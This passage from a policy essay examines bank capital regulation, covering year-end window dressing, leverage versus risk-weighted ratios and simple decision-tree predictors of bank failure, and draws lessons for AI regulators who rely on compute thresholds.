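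The review preliminarily found that the 2018 changes did not cause these delays. This differs from the Federal Reserve's own earlier review, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said the new one appeared to "rewrite history". Even if the new review is right, stricter rules would have applied to SVB without a supervisor having to decide to act. But they might not have revealed the problem, because stress tests usually assume that interest rates fall in a recession, which would have made SVB's bonds look safer.

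### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Ten of the 12 original Basel indicators, which make up nearly 87% of the score, measure a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking briefly at year-end. Suppose a bank has a score of 140 and €500 billion in risk-weighted assets. If it cuts its score by 15 points at the end of December, it drops off the list and needs €5 billion less capital.

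*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) estimated quarterly changes in the scores of 166 large EU banks from 2014 to 2020. Banks on the global list lowered their scores at year-end by nearly 20 points on average, and some by more than 70. Other banks' scores fell much less.

As many as 13 banks benefited. Three would otherwise have joined the list, and ten would have been in a higher band in at least one year. Together they avoided more than €31 billion in capital requirements. The true reductions may be larger, because quarterly data miss any shrinking that banks do at the end of every quarter.

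Some of this may not have been deliberate. Some taxes depend on year-end figures, and customers may want more cash then. But among the banks on the global list, those with less capital to spare shrank more, which suggests that the rules influenced them. Research by the Basel Committee attributes about half of the year-end decline to window dressing, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

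In March 2024 the Committee proposed averaging most indicators over the year (BusinessLIVE, *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules*, 2024). The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would also average some of them (Forvis Mazars, *An Overview of the Modernization of the US Regulatory Capital Framework*). American officials tried another remedy in 1869, when they began asking banks for reports on surprise dates (Haldane and Madouros, *The dog and the frisbee*, 2012).

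### Simple and complex predictors of failure

That paper, a speech by two Bank of England officials, argues that complex rules can work worse than simple ones when the future is uncertain. Its title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant instead of calculating the flight path. By contrast, the international rules on bank capital grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010, and a large bank might have to make several million calculations to apply them.

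Haldane and Madouros compared two measures of a bank's ability to absorb losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. Suppose two banks each have $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, so both have a leverage ratio of 4%. One holds only mortgages, which count at half their value, so its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. The other holds only business loans, which count in full, so its risk-weighted ratio is 4%. The risk-weighted ratio is more informative than the leverage ratio only if the weights are right.

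Later Bank of England studies repeated the comparison with more measures. The table gives the better predictor in each test.

| Study | Banks | Failures | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Madouros | About 100 large banks worldwide | 37 | Leverage ratio |
| Haldane and Madouros | About 8,500 US banks, mostly small | 442 | Risk-weighted ratio |
| *Taking uncertainty seriously* | 116 large banks in 25 countries | 42 | Leverage ratio |
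| Buckmann and colleagues | 76 large banks worldwide | Not stated | Leverage ratio |

In the first test, banks that later failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those of survivors, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. The results were reversed for small American banks. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. The other possible reason is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so some may have met it while choosing riskier assets.

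Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found more support for the second explanation. Among large North American banks, which also had to meet a leverage rule, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor. Elsewhere, where regulators had set minimums only for the risk-weighted ratio, leverage predicted better. This fits Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to target it, though regional differences in banks' risks could also explain the pattern.

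### One measure, several tests or a fitted formula

A regulator can also combine measures without weighting them. *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper from 2014, proposes a short decision tree:

1. Flag the bank if its leverage ratio is below 4.1%.
2. Flag it if the market value of its shares is less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets.
3. Clear it if its wholesale funding is below $177 billion.
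4. Flag it if its loans exceed 1.4 times its deposits, and otherwise clear it.

The tree flags the Swiss bank UBS at the first step, because its leverage ratio in 2006 was only 1.7%. Its other results looked good, and in a weighted formula they might have offset the low ratio. UBS later needed government support. The tree clears Wachovia, an American bank that failed because of its large holdings of risky mortgages, which none of the four steps measures.

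Overall, the tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed and 50% of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone, with a cut-off of 4.15%, flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors. Applied to the full sample of 42 failures and 74 survivors, those rates give the tree about three more correctly flagged failures and about eleven more false positives. The tree is therefore the better rule only if missing a failure is more than about three times as bad as a false positive.

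Buckmann and colleagues reached a similar result when they flagged any bank that fell below a minimum for leverage, risk-weighted capital or stable funding. Using all three minimums was no better than using leverage alone to detect up to 80% of failures, but it produced fewer false positives when detecting a larger share.

The combined rule also allowed a less strict cut-off for each measure. To catch 85% of failures, a rule based only on leverage had to flag banks with a leverage ratio below 5%, while the combined rule could set its leverage cut-off at 4.15%. A regulator who cares most about false negatives therefore has good reason to use a few tests and flag any case that fails at least one.

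Formulas with fitted weights need more data. Haldane and Madouros fitted a formula to five standard indicators of a bank's health, using random samples of American banks, and tested it on other banks. With samples of 100 banks, the formula predicted failure worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than giving every bank the same probability of failure. With samples of 1,000, it did better than the uniform probability but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

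About 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 contains roughly five failures and a sample of 1,000 about 52. The larger sample just meets the rule of thumb of ten failures per weight, but the five-factor formula still performed worse than a single indicator.

High accuracy can also be misleading when failures are rare. A Federal Reserve note (2025) describes a model that uses 14 financial characteristics to classify 7,184 small American banks, 95% of them correctly. Only 5.4% of the banks failed, so predicting that none would fail would have been right 94.6% of the time. The model may still be good at ranking banks by risk, but the 95% figure is weak evidence of that.

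The case for leverage is also narrower than it looks from the number of studies, because the tests on large banks use overlapping samples from one crisis, when banks had borrowed heavily and relied on wholesale funding. SVB's problems in 2023 were different. Most of its customers' money was in bonds, and its loans came to less than half of their deposits, so it would have looked safe on the tree's last test.

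### Lessons for AI regulators

The bank studies support using a few measures with separate cut-offs, but they don't show that compute should be one of them. Researchers could tell that leverage was a good predictor of failure because they knew which banks had failed. AI regulators cannot yet compare compute with other measures in this way, let alone fit weights to a long list of factors.

AI developers are likely to game such measures too, though in different ways from banks. A bank can reduce its assets for a reporting date, but a developer can't reduce a finished model's training compute. It could instead limit access to a model while a regulator counts users, or switch off tools before a test. Averages over several months and unannounced tests would make this harder. Goodhart's law is also a concern, because much of the evidence linking compute to ability predates laws that attach duties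 to compute. Developers now have a reason to look for abilities that require less training compute.

The sources of danger can also change. Rules designed around the failures of 2008 missed the combination of bond losses and uninsured deposits at SVB, much as a training-compute threshold misses abilities that come from extra computation during use. An AI regulator should therefore be able to add a measure quickly and to examine a system that no existing measure selects. A spending threshold for AI developers, like an asset threshold for banks, can miss a small but dangerous organisation.

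American national banks have filed regular financial reports since the 1860s, and supervisors can compare decades of audited accounts with hundreds of failures. Without such a record, AI regulators will find it much harder to discover that a rule uses the wrong measures, so they can't treat a few years without a disaster as evidence that the rule works.
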